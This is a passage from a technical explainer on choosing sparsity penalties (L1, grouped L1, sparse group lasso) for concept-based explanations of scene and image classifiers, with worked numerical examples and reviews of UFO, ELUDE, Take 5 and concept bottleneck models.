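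| car | 0 | 0 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 |

The grouped penalty keeps the weights of "bed" for living rooms and "sofa" for bedrooms, which an L1 penalty of the same strength removed. When $\lambda$ reaches 2, the grouped penalty drops "car" and "sky", keeps "bed", and barely keeps "sofa". The largest weight of "sofa" is no bigger than that of "sky", but its additional weight of −0.5 for bedrooms makes its row slightly longer.

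Real concepts are correlated, so Simon and colleagues update one row at a time and hold the others fixed. Let $X_j$ be the column of values for concept $j$, and let $R_{-j}$ be the part of the network's scores that the other concepts leave unexplained. The update is

$$W_{j\cdot} \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lVert X_j \rVert^2} \max\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert X_j^\top R_{-j} \rVert},\; 0\Big)\, X_j^\top R_{-j}.$$

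The algorithm cycles through the concepts until the rows stop changing. Yuan and Lin had already derived an update of this form for groups of inputs, after transforming the columns within each group to be uncorrelated. Grouping by class makes that step unnecessary because all the weights in a row multiply the same column of data.

### Why a row vanishes whole

The length of a row has a kink at only one point, where all of its weights are zero. From there, a small step in any direction raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The fastest the mismatch can fall is the length of its gradient, so the row stays at zero when

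$$\sqrt{\sum_c g_{jc}^2} \;\le\; \lambda ,$$

where $g_{jc}$ is the same gradient as before (for yes/no concepts and cross-entropy, the explanation's miscount for class $c$ among the photographs with the concept). The L1 penalty compares each of these miscounts with $\lambda$ separately. The grouped penalty compares their combined length. Suppose $\lambda$ is 100 and a concept's miscounts are 60, 60, −60 and −60 in four classes. An L1 penalty leaves the concept out of every class, but the combined length is 120, so the grouped penalty lets it in. As Liu and colleagues put it, selection depends on a feature's strength across the tasks jointly.

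Once a row has one non-zero weight, its length no longer has a kink where another weight in the row is zero. The derivative of the row's length with respect to $W_{jc}$ is $W_{jc}/\lVert W_{j\cdot} \rVert$, which is zero when $W_{jc}$ is zero. That weight therefore stays at exactly zero only if the mismatch also has zero slope there, which almost never happens with real data. (The example keeps its zeros because the unpenalised weights were exactly zero.) So each surviving concept generally has a non-zero weight for every class, and the number of concepts per class equals the total number of surviving concepts. An explanation of 365 classes with 16 surviving concepts has 5,840 non-zero weights, although many of them may be tiny.

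A rare class therefore no longer ends up with an empty column, as it could under an L1 penalty, but its weights may still be of little use. In the earlier example of 80 bowling-alley photographs, all with bowling pins, the explanation at $\lambda = 100$ undercounts bowling alleys by nearly 80 and spreads the surplus over the other classes. If there are many other classes, the combined length of these errors stays close to 80, which is below $\lambda$, so the penalty removes "bowling pins". The bowling-alley column instead contains weights for sky, floor and other concepts that help explain the common classes.

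Adding an L1 term can also produce zeros inside the surviving rows. *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification* (2012) does this for softmax models, with a setting $\alpha$ that gives the pure grouped penalty at 0 and the pure L1 penalty at 1. *Pretraining and the Lasso* (2024) instead fits a softmax model with the grouped penalty to all the classes, then fits a separate yes/no model for each class. Each yes/no model carries over part of the first model's score and puts a higher penalty on features that the first model left out.

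### The algorithm for softmax

Under softmax, the row update no longer has a closed form, because changing one class's score changes every class's probability. Simon and colleagues solve a series of squared-error problems instead. Let $Y$ be the matrix of the network's choices, with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the matrix of probabilities $P$ from the current weights.
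2. Set $t = 2\max p(1-p)$, where the maximum is over all photographs and classes, and use $(Y - P)/t$ as the residuals.
3. Cycle through the row updates, with $\lambda/t$ in place of $\lambda$, until the rows settle.
4. Return to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when they no longer change.

The number $t$ replaces the curvature of the loss. Each photograph has its own curvature matrix, $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and these matrices would make even the approximate problem awkward to solve. Simon and colleagues prove that $t$ times the identity matrix is at least as large as all of them, so they use it instead. Because $t$ never exceeds 1/2, fixing it at 1/2 would guarantee that no round makes the true objective worse. Recomputing $t$ each round allows longer steps, but the bound is then guaranteed only at the current weights.

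Suppose the network assigns equal numbers of photographs to bedroom, living room and street. Before the first update, all concept weights are zero, so the explanation gives each class a probability of 1/3. For 300 photographs with a bed, it predicts 100 in each class, but the network classifies 265 as bedrooms, 30 as living rooms and 5 as streets. The shortfalls are 165, −70 and −95, which form a vector with a Euclidean length of about 203. If $\lambda$ is 100, the update multiplies them by $1 - 100/203$, or about 0.51, and divides by $300t$, which is about 133. The new row for "bed" is (0.63, −0.27, −0.36). With an L1 penalty of 100 instead, only the bedroom weight would have become nonzero.

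#### Each row sums to zero

The three weights in that row add up to zero. Simon and colleagues prove that this holds for every row of the final solution. Adding the same number to all of a concept's weights leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the penalty alone decides between the shifted versions. A row shifted by $\delta$ has squared length $\sum_c (W_{jc} - \delta)^2$, which is smallest when $\delta$ is the row's mean. The shortest version is therefore the one with a mean of zero. (The proof printed in the paper swaps the original and centered rows in its key line, but the result is correct.)

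The L1 penalty is lower for (3, 0, 0) than for the equivalent row (2, −1, −1), but the grouped penalty is lower for (2, −1, −1) because that row's length is 2.45 instead of 3.

Under a grouped softmax fit, a weight describes how a concept moves a class relative to the average class. If a concept matters for only one of 365 classes, weights of 3 for that class and 0 for each of the others become 2.99 and −0.008. Treating the 364 negative weights as findings about those classes would be misleading. The lemma depends on the softmax, so it does not apply to one-against-the-rest models or to explanations that match raw scores by squared error.

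### Fixing the number of concepts in UFO

*UFO* (2023) used a grouped penalty to explain the same kind of ResNet18 scene classifier as *ELUDE*, again with ADE20k as the probe dataset. The user chooses the total number of concepts, $K$, in advance. Ramaswamy and colleagues set $K$ to 16 for the indoor/outdoor model and to 32 for the 16 scene groups and the full classifier. For the full classifier, they explained only the 20 scenes most common in ADE20k. They started with 309 concepts that each occurred in at least 20 training images, then removed some that were strongly correlated with others.

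Besides $W$, *UFO* learns a second linear model that predicts concept scores from the network's internal features. One part of the loss measures how well the explanation mimics the network, and another measures how well the predicted concepts match the human labels. To select concepts, training sorts the $C$ rows of $W$ by length and adds a penalty on all but the $K$ longest:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{shortest } C-K \text{ rows}} \;\sum_c W_{jc}^2 .$$

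The weight on this term starts low so that the explanation can use every concept at first, then increases during training. By the end, the procedure forces the $C - K$ shortest rows to zero.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call this a group lasso and cite Yuan and Lin, but their printed formula sums squared row lengths. A squared length has no kink at zero, so the penalty behaves like ridge. In the uncorrelated case, a penalty weight of 100 shrinks a row of length 2 to about 0.01, and no finite weight shrinks it to zero. The exact zeros must therefore come from a final cutoff that sets small values to zero. They would probably have needed this cutoff even with the square root restored, because Adam, their gradient method, tends to oscillate around a kink without reaching it exactly.

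The standard group lasso also shrinks the weights of every concept it keeps, whereas *UFO* exempts the $K$ longest rows from the penalty. This exemption makes the penalty non-convex. With two concepts, one class and $K = 1$, for example, the penalty is the smaller of the two squared weights. It is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.25 halfway between them, and a convex function can't exceed the average of its endpoints at the midpoint. Which concepts are kept can therefore depend on the starting weights and on how quickly the penalty rises, because a row that is not among the $K$ longest early on gets shrunk further. The user does, however, get exactly $K$ concepts without searching for the right $\lambda$.

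#### How closely the explanations matched

*UFO* compares explanations that take concepts as yes/no labels, probabilities, or raw scores with no fixed range. It fits each version either to the network's full output or to its top class alone. The table shows the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's on the test photographs, so lower is better.

| Concept values | Indoor/outdoor, full output | Indoor/outdoor, top class | 16 groups, full output | 16 groups, top class |
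|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Raw scores | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For the 20 individual scenes, raw scores beat yes/no labels by 2.20 to 4.12 on the full output, and by 23.80 to 60.43 when the fit used only the top class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand, with yes/no labels the easiest and raw scores the hardest. Only one of the table's four columns has that order, the one for 16 groups fitted to the full output. For the indoor/outdoor model fitted to the full output, yes/no labels (4.20) did better than probabilities (6.79). When explanations were fitted to the top class, raw scores were the worst of the three for the indoor/outdoor model and second best for the 16 groups. The results support only the narrower claim that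 raw scores are the most faithful when the explanation is fitted to the full output. Even this may partly reflect information leakage, since a raw score can carry more information from the network's features than whether the concept is present.

The paper also reports that fitting to the full output gives smaller gaps than fitting to the top class. This is almost guaranteed, because the full-output fits directly minimise a distance of this kind. The one exception is the indoor/outdoor model with probabilities, where the gap is 6.79 when fitting to the full output and 5.00 when fitting to the top class. This suggests that training either stopped short of the best fit or produced a fit that did not carry over to new photographs.

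The distances are hard to interpret on their own. Two probability distributions can be at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, so most of these figures must be on another scale. The three encodings also started from different candidate lists, because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for each one. $K$ was the same for all three encodings of a given model, so the table shows how the encoding affects fidelity but not how much fidelity is lost by shortening the list. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* still treats some loss of faithfulness as inevitable when an explanation is simplified. That view is compatible with *UFO*'s figures but does not depend on them.

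The choice of target changed the selected concepts more than the table shows. With yes/no labels, the explanation fitted to the full output gave its three largest weights for "bedroom" to bed, building and pillow, while the one fitted to the top class gave them to cap, buffet and saucepan. Across all six versions, two explanations shared a median of one of their ten strongest concepts for the 16 groups and for the individual scenes, and two for the indoor/outdoor model.

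The missing shrinkage may partly explain the saucepan result. If no photograph that the network calls a bedroom contains a saucepan, cross-entropy keeps falling as the saucepan's weight for "bedroom" becomes more negative, and *UFO*'s penalty does not limit that weight once "saucepan" is among the $K$ concepts kept. A standard grouped penalty would, because it grows with the length of the concept's row of weights.

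## Choosing between few concepts per class and few in total

L1 and grouped L1 penalties can select almost completely different concepts to explain the same classifier, even in an example small enough to work out by hand.

### One example under both penalties

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into bedrooms, kitchens and streets, and the probe dataset has labels for five concepts. Assume squared error and uncorrelated, rescaled concepts again. Without a penalty, the best weights are:

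| | bedroom | kitchen | street | largest weight | row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 2.42 |
| sky | −1.3 | −1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.64 |
| bed | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| stove | −0.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| car | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.04 |

(The "largest weight" column ignores signs.)

"Floor" and "sky" separate rooms from streets, so they are moderately useful for all three classes. "Bed", "stove" and "car" are each very useful for one class and nearly useless for the other two.

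The L1 penalty moves every weight toward zero by $\lambda$, and the grouped penalty shortens every row by $\lambda$. Here are the results with $\lambda = 1.5$ for L1 and $\lambda = 2.2$ for the grouped penalty:

| | L1 | Grouped L1 |
|---|---|---|
| floor | (0, 0, 0) | (0.13, 0.13, −0.13) |
| sky | (0, 0, 0.4) | (−0.22, −0.22, 0.32) |
| bed | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| stove | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
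| car | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| **Concepts per class** | 1, 1 and 2 | 2, 2 and 2 |
| **Total concepts** | 4 | 2 |

L1 drops "floor" because none of its weights reaches 1.5. The grouped penalty keeps "floor" because its three weights of 1.4 give its row a length of 2.42, which is above the cutoff of 2.2. It drops "bed", "stove" and "car" because their rows are shorter than the cutoff. "Sky" is the only concept that both penalties keep.

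Each selection is the best one for the count that its penalty limits. When concepts are uncorrelated, keeping a weight at full size reduces the squared error in proportion to the square of that weight. At full size, the four weights that L1 kept would give 61% of the reduction that all 15 weights give, and no other four would give more. "Floor" and "sky" together would give 51%, and the next best pair of concepts 44%.

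The grouped explanation gives bedrooms and kitchens identical weights, so it can be used to distinguish either room from a street but not the two rooms from each other. The L1 explanation separates the two rooms with "bed" and "stove", but it gives "sky" a weight only for streets. Someone comparing the columns might conclude that sky has no bearing on bedrooms, although its unpenalised weight there was −1.3.

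Adjusting $\lambda$ does not turn one selection into the other. As $\lambda$ falls, L1 selects "bed", "stove" and "car" first, then "sky", and finally "floor", so it never selects only "floor" and "sky". The grouped penalty selects "sky" first, then "floor", and then the other three.

### Concepts for one class and concepts for many

In general, L1 selects concepts in order of their strength for a single class, while the grouped penalty combines their strength across all classes.

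Vogt and Roth (2012), in *A Complete Analysis of the $\ell_{1,p}$ Group-Lasso*, treat both penalties as members of one family:

$$P(W) = \sum_j \Big( \sum_c \lvert W_{jc} \rvert^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the L1 penalty and $p = 2$ gives the grouped L1 penalty. As $p$ goes to infinity, the penalty on each row depends only on the largest weight in that row. A concept with a weight of 2.0 for bedrooms can then have weights of up to 2.0 for every other class without increasing the penalty.

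For each $p$, they derive the condition under which a row stays at zero. The row's gradients $g_{jc}$ must satisfy

$$\Big( \sum_c \lvert g_{jc} \rvert^q \Big)^{1/q} \le \lambda, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

In the uncorrelated case, these gradients are just the unpenalised weights with their signs reversed. The left-hand side is therefore the penalty strength at which a concept enters the explanation:

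| | $p = 1$ (L1) | $p = 1.5$ | $p = 2$ (grouped L1) | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 1.90 | 2.24 | 2.64 | 4.50 |
| floor | 1.40 | 2.02 | 2.42 | 4.20 |
| bed, stove, car | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.60 |

The specialised concepts enter first at $p = 1$ and last at $p = 2$. At $p = 1.5$, "floor" and "bed" are almost tied.

The grouped penalty favors general concepts more as the number of classes grows. If a concept's weights all have the same size, its row length is that size times the square root of the number of classes. With 365 scene classes, a concept with a weight of ±0.105 for every scene has the same row length as one with a weight of 2.0 for one scene and zero for the rest. A concept like "grille door", the strongest one for "jail cell" in *ELUDE*'s explanation of 365 scenes, would probably be among the first removed.

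The two penalties are the same for a single output score, and they also agree for a softmax model with two classes if $\lambda$ is rescaled. With two classes, only the difference $d$ between a concept's two weights affects the probabilities. The smallest possible penalty for a given $d$ is $\lvert d \rvert$ under L1 and $\lvert d \rvert / \sqrt{2}$ under the grouped penalty, so multiplying the grouped penalty's $\lambda$ by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same explanation as L1. The choice between them matters only with three or more classes, or when the explanation has to match several separate scores.

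### UFO's comparison with ELUDE

Ramaswamy and colleagues make the same distinction in *UFO*. They say that the L1 penalty in *ELUDE* minimises the number of concepts for each target class, though the total may be large, while their own grouped penalty minimises the total.

They then compared the two methods on the 16 scene groups. Since *ELUDE* selects concepts class by class, they changed their own method to do the same, fitting a separate explanation to each scene group with yes/no labels and eight concepts. They counted how many of those concepts *ELUDE* had also selected. The overlap was larger for scene groups that were more common in the probe dataset.

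The comparison shows how two ways of choosing concepts for a single class differ. *ELUDE* fixes a penalty strength, while the modified *UFO* fixes the number of concepts. The comparison does not test grouping, because the L1 and grouped L1 penalties are the same when an explanation has only one column of weights.

Even the link with frequency is hard to interpret. *ELUDE*'s published explanation has fewer than five concepts for at least eight of the 16 scene groups. If the comparison used that explanation, at most four of another method's eight concepts could have matched in any of those groups. The overlap for rare groups could therefore be low because *ELUDE* kept so few concepts for them, even if both methods ranked the concepts in the same order.

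A direct test would fit both penalties to all 16 groups with the same photographs and candidate concepts, then compare their fidelity twice, once at the same total number of concepts and once at the same average number per class. Each penalty would probably have higher fidelity when matched on the count it limits, as in the worked example, but real concepts are correlated and the margin could be small.

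### How large the total becomes

Limiting each class to a few concepts can do little to limit the total number, as recent bottleneck models show. De Santis and colleagues trained such models with an elastic net penalty that was 99% L1 and 1% squared. They adjusted its strength until classes used five concepts on average (an NEC of 5). They did this for CUB (200 bird species), ISIC2018 (seven kinds of skin lesion) and ImageNet (1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals).

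| | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts available | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Total concepts at NEC = 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Total concepts at NCC = 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | 72.5% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy at NCC = 5 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

With an NEC of 5, the total number of concepts is at most the number available or five times the number of classes, whichever is smaller. These limits were 278, 35 and 2,648, and the models used 91%, 83% and 88% of them. On average, each concept a model kept had a non-zero weight for about four bird species on CUB but only 1.2 kinds of lesion on ISIC2018.

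#### Counting the concepts behind a decision

The NCC in the table is the number of contributing concepts. De Santis and colleagues introduced it because limiting the NEC also limits the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the classifier can use at most 15 concepts, which may be too few if the photographs within a class vary a lot. ImageNet's pineapple photographs, for example, show both peeled fruit and fruit growing in a field, which may need different concepts even though each photograph needs only a few.

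The NCC measures how many concepts account for most of a score. The contribution of concept $j$ to class $c$ for photograph $x_i$ is the size of its score times its weight,

$$u_{jc}^{(i)} = \lvert a_j(x_i)\, W_{jc} \rvert .$$

The NCC is the number of these contributions, taken from largest to smallest, needed to reach a share $\tau$ of their sum, averaged over all photographs and all classes. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95.

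For one ImageNet photograph of a bridegroom, the largest contributions to the correct class were:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | 4.07 |
| group of people in celebratory or formal attire | 2.06 |
| men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie | 1.62 |
| wedding dress bodice and upper skirt | 1.27 |
| standing person in formal or distinctive clothing | 0.46 |
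| the other 2,643 concepts together | 0.26 |

These add up to 9.74, and 95% of that is 9.25. The first four reach 9.02 and the fifth brings the sum to 9.48, so the count for this photograph and class is five. (This assumes that the small contributions do not include large positive and negative ones that cancel.)

At $\tau = 1$, the NCC equals the NEC if no concept score is ever exactly zero, which is a reasonable assumption for continuous scores. With yes/no labels, the NCC at $\tau = 1$ is usually lower than the NEC because it leaves out concepts that are absent from the image.

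Limiting the NCC rather than the NEC to 5 raised accuracy by about one point on CUB and ImageNet and by 3.4 points on ISIC2018. The larger gain on ISIC2018 fits the argument about few classes, since that dataset has only seven. The change also raised the total number of concepts there from 29 to 47.

#### Concepts with any influence at all

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter measure of sparsity. It counts a concept as active for a photograph if the concept's score is not zero and it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. The paper reports that typically 90% of the available concepts are active for each photograph.

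The share varied across the older models they tested. In Label-free CBM it was 94% on ImageNet, over 99% on CUB and 91% on the Places365 scenes. In VLG-CBM, which they ran with an NEC of 5, it was 70%, 99% and 63%. The 90% figure is therefore a rough summary, and it is an average per photograph, not a total for the whole dataset. But the total cannot be lower than that average, and the two are nearly equal when scores are almost never exactly zero. VLG-CBM used about 3,019 concepts for an average ImageNet photograph while limiting the average class to five.

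The count has no cut-off, so almost all of these influences could be negligible. By this definition, the ImageNet model with an NCC of 5 from De Santis and colleagues would have about 2,572 active concepts for every photograph. The NCC is lower partly because it uses a 95% cut-off and partly because it counts concepts for one class at a time instead of all 1,000 together.

### When shared concepts improve the fit

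A grouped penalty assumes that the same concepts matter for many classes. Vogt and Roth tested what happens when that assumption is only partly true. They generated 50 artificial yes/no classification tasks with 500 features, of which 2% were relevant. Each task had 200 examples, a third of them held out for testing. In successive rounds, the tasks shared 100%, 75%, 50% and 30% of their relevant features.

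| Shared pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% | All the grouped penalties did significantly better than separate L1 models, with no significant differences among them. |
| 75% | Grouped penalties still did better than separate models, but $p = \infty$ did less well than before. |
| 50% | $p = 1.5$ and $p = 2$ did significantly better than all other methods. $p = \infty$ did worse than separate models. |
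| 30% | $p = 1.5$ did best. $p = 3$ and $p = \infty$ did worse than separate models. |

A model fitted to all the tasks together with one L1 penalty performed almost exactly like separate models when the features were fully shared, as one would expect from L1.

The standard grouped penalty ($p = 2$) still worked well when the tasks shared only half the pattern, but when they shared 30%, a weaker link between tasks worked better. Two tests on real data gave similar results. In predicting 943 people's film ratings from 19 genres, with each person as a task, $p = 1.5$ and $p = 2$ beat all the other methods. On two prostate cancer datasets with 12,600 genes in common, every grouped penalty beat separate models, and $p = 1.5$ did best.

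These experiments measured prediction error and did not require the methods to use the same number of features. They also favoured sharing because data was scarce, with about 133 training examples per artificial task for 500 features. Concept explanations often have more data relative to the number of concepts. For its 16 scene groups, *ELUDE* had more than 100 times as many photographs as concepts, and every photograph counts as an example for every class. Evidence from other classes is mainly useful for rare classes, but a grouped penalty may remove the one concept a rare class depends on, as in the bowling pin example.

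#### Sharing decided before fitting

In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of assigning concepts to classes before training: a separate list for each class, one list for all classes, and a mixture of the two. To make the mixture, they merge concepts that respond to the photographs in nearly the same way and assign the merged concept to every class that had one of the originals. Each class can also keep up to $K$ concepts of its own.

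The mixture had the best accuracy in the comparison. Across 11 datasets, accuracy rose sharply when $K$ went from 0 to 1 and levelled off after $K = 2$. The combined score for accuracy and compactness was highest at $K = 1$. This suggests that a mostly shared vocabulary with one or two specialised concepts per class works well, but neither penalty reliably produces one by itself.

Some of the benefit of exclusive concepts, seen in the jump from 0 to 1, may come from how the concepts are labeled. Zhao and colleagues mark a concept as present only in photographs from the classes it belongs to, so a concept that belongs to one class is never marked as present in any other, whatever the photograph shows. De Santis and colleagues point out that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. They replaced the concepts of another model that labels them this way with random words,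 and the model still came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB with one or two concepts per prediction.

### Limiting more than one count

Someone may want a short list of concepts for each class and a short list overall. Two common methods produce both, and a third approach limits the concepts for each photograph.

#### Both penalties at once

The sparse group lasso adds the two penalties together:

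$$P(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_{j,c} \lvert W_{jc} \rvert + \lambda_2 \sum_j \lVert W_{j\cdot} \rVert_2 .$$

When concepts are uncorrelated, its solution takes two steps. First move each weight toward zero by $\lambda_1$, then shorten what is left of each row by $\lambda_2$. With $\lambda_1 = 1.0$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.8$, the bedroom, kitchen and street example becomes:

| | after the first step | remaining length | final weights |
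|---|---|---|---|
| floor | (0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | 0.69 | (0, 0, 0) |
| sky | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.9) | 0.99 | (−0.06, −0.06, 0.18) |
| bed | (1.0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | (0.2, 0, 0) |
| stove | (0, 1.0, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| car | (0, 0, 1.0) | 1.00 | (0, 0, 0.2) |

Each class now has two concepts, and there are four in total. These are the same four that L1 kept, but "sky" has a weight for all three classes, so the explanation shows that sky is evidence against both kinds of room. "Bed" and "stove" still separate the rooms from each other.

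The disadvantage is having to set two penalty strengths. Raising $\lambda_1$ mainly reduces the number of concepts per class, and raising $\lambda_2$ mainly reduces the total number of concepts. But each affects both counts, so reaching a particular combination of counts requires searching over pairs of values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

#### A fixed pool, then a limit for each class

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, apply the two limits one after the other. They work with a network's own internal features, which have no names, and aim for 50 features in total and about five per class. The selection works as follows:

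1. Fit a linear layer with a grouped penalty, starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until one feature outside the pool gets a non-zero row.
2. Add that feature to the pool and start again. Features already in the pool stay in the model.
3. Stop when the pool contains 50 features.
4. Fit a new layer to the pool with an elastic net, and choose the penalty strength that leaves about five features per class.
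5. Fine-tune the rest of the network so that its features adapt to the sparse layer.

Fifty features are enough to give each class its own combination of five, because there are about 2.1 million such combinations. With 200 bird species, an average of 20 species share each feature.

The results make it possible to see separately how much each of the two limits reduces accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet50 on four datasets of similar-looking classes, with the accuracy after fine-tuning in parentheses.

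| | All 2,048 features for every class | About 5 per class, from 2,048 | About 5 per class, from a pool of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 86.6% | 84.0% (86.5%) | 81.7% (84.0%) |
| Aircraft | 91.4% | 90.7% (91.1%) | 89.8% (90.1%) |
| Birds (NABirds) | 84.4% | 81.0% (84.0%) | 79.8% (81.7%) |
| Cars | 93.6% | 92.1% (93.3%) | 91.1% (92.0%) |

Before fine-tuning, the limit of five per class lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.4 points, and the pool lowered it by another 0.9 to 2.3. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the first loss, but the pool still lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model scored 76.7% with all the features available and 72.8% with the pool.

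The figures before fine-tuning are more relevant to explaining a finished classifier, because fine-tuning would change it. In those figures, cutting the vocabulary from 2,048 features to 50 lowered the score by little more than two points at worst. The drop might be larger with human-labelled concepts, since they were not trained for the task and a pool of 50 may leave out a concept that no other can replace.

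The same steps would work for a linear concept explanation. A grouped penalty would choose the concepts worth labelling, and a separate L1 fit would then reduce the number of concepts in each class's column. One weakness is that early choices are permanent, so a general concept that enters the pool first stays there even if more specific concepts added later make it unnecessary.

#### A different selection for each photograph

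Schrodi and colleagues add a step before the linear layer to choose concepts for each photograph. Their model measures how closely a photograph's internal features match each concept and subtracts a learned offset. It then keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The remaining concepts go through an ordinary sparse linear layer.

On ImageNet, this reduced the active concepts per photograph from all 3,000 to 42, and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.3%. On Places365, the share of active concepts fell from 100% to 8.9%, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. On CUB, the share fell to 32%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Participants in a user study also found these explanations much easier to understand than Label-free CBM's, but the two models used different concepts, so the number of concepts may not have been the reason.

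The selection shortens individual explanations but not the full list of concepts. The length of that list matters here because the concepts start out as unnamed groups of image crops. Schrodi and colleagues tried to name them with GPT-4o, but many of the descriptions were poor and they had to edit some by hand.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each concept an on/off switch instead of using a fixed $k$. For each photograph, a linear layer computes the probability that each concept is on, and training samples the switches from those probabilities. The number of concepts can therefore differ between a simple photograph and a cluttered one. The model also uses concepts for the whole image, such as "arctic fox", to determine which detailed concepts it may detect in smaller patches.

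Switches do not guarantee a short list of concepts. When Schrodi and colleagues added such a selector to their own model, it left 67% of the concepts active on ImageNet, 49% on Places365 and all of them on CUB. Keeping the top $k$ gives much more direct control over the number of concepts.

An explanation fitted on yes/no labels needs these penalties less, because absent concepts contribute nothing to the score. If a photograph still contains too many concepts to list, the explanation can show only those that make up 95% of the score, as the NCC does, without refitting the model.

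### Matching the penalty to the purpose

The right penalty depends on how the reader will use the explanation. If they need to compare two similar classes, the selected concepts are worth checking, because a grouped penalty may keep only concepts that don't help distinguish those classes.

| Purpose | Suitable penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing one class | L1, fitted to that class against the rest | It keeps the concepts that matter most for the class, whether or not other classes use them. |
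| Comparing classes | Grouped L1, or the sparse group lasso if the classes also need concepts of their own | The classes have weights on the same concepts, so their columns are easier to compare. |
| Labelling new photographs with a limited vocabulary | Grouped L1, followed by L1 within the chosen pool if the columns are too long | The cost of labelling depends on the total number of concepts. |
| Explaining single decisions | Either penalty, with a separate selection for each photograph | A limit on the weights does not directly limit how many concepts affect one output. |

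## How concept frequency and scaling decide what survives

The worked examples so far used concepts rescaled to vary by the same amount. But a raw yes/no label that is 1 in half of the photographs varies much more than a label that is 1 in 2% of them. Without rescaling, both penalties favor the more common label.

### Covariance decides which concept enters first

A concept enters a class's column when its miscount for that class exceeds $\lambda$. Before any concept has a weight, the explanation consists only of its constants. If these carry no penalty, it gives every photograph the same probability of belonging to the class, namely $p$, the share of photographs that the network put there. Let $q$ be the concept's frequency and $n$ the number of photographs. Among the $nq$ photographs with the concept, the explanation expects $nqp$ to be in the class, so

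$$g_{jc} = nqp - n\Pr(\text{concept and class}) = -n\operatorname{Cov}(\text{concept}, \text{class}).$$

The covariance of two yes/no variables is

$$\operatorname{Cov} = r\sqrt{q(1-q)\,p(1-p)},$$

where $r$ is their correlation. The two factors under the root depend only on how common the concept and the class are.

Suppose the network classifies 1,000 of 10,000 photographs as kitchens, so $p = 0.1$. "Floor" appears in half of all photographs and in 80% of the kitchens. "Dishwasher" appears in 2% of all photographs, and 94% of those are kitchens.

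| | floor | dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the concept | 5,000 | 200 |
| Kitchens among them | 800 | 188 |
| Kitchens expected | 500 | 20 |
| Correlation with "kitchen" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Covariance with "kitchen" | 0.030 | 0.0168 |

As $\lambda$ falls, "floor" enters at 300 and "dishwasher" would enter only at 168, even though "dishwasher" has twice the correlation. Standardising the concepts (dividing each label by its standard deviation $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$) reverses the order. The standard deviations are 0.5 for "floor" and 0.14 for "dishwasher", so the thresholds become 600 and 1,200.

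An exhaustive search for the best single concept would also choose "dishwasher". With squared error, a single concept explains a share $r^2$ of the variation in the class, which is 16% for "dishwasher" and 4% for "floor". The unscaled penalty picks "floor", the worse concept, because it needs a smaller weight to correct the same number of errors.

The formula determines only which concept enters first. For later concepts, the miscount is calculated from the errors that remain after the earlier concepts are included, so overlap between concepts also matters. When the explanation is fitted to the network's scores by squared error, the standard deviation of the class's score replaces $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

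### Rare classes keep fewer concepts

The formula treats the class and the concept alike, so a rare class is at the same disadvantage as a rare concept. Suppose the network also classifies 100 of the 10,000 photographs as wine cellars. "Floor" appears in 80% of those 100, the same share as in kitchens, and "wine rack" appears in 20 photographs, 19 of which are wine cellars.

| Class and concept | Correlation | Miscount, unscaled | Threshold after standardising |
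|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, floor | 0.20 | 300 | 600 |
| kitchen, dishwasher | 0.40 | 168 | 1,200 |
| wine cellar, floor | 0.06 | 30 | 60 |
| wine cellar, wine rack | 0.42 | 18.8 | 421 |

On unscaled labels with $\lambda = 25$, both kitchen concepts are above the threshold. For wine cellars, the rare class, only "floor" is above it, and the concept that distinguishes the class falls below.

Standardising the concepts puts "wine rack" ahead of "floor" for wine cellars, but it doesn't correct for class frequency. "Wine rack" therefore still enters for wine cellars after "floor" enters for kitchens, although its correlation with its class is twice as high. One correction is to give each class its own penalty strength, $\lambda_c = \lambda\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$, where $p_c$ is the class's frequency. With standardised concepts, entry then depends only on correlation.

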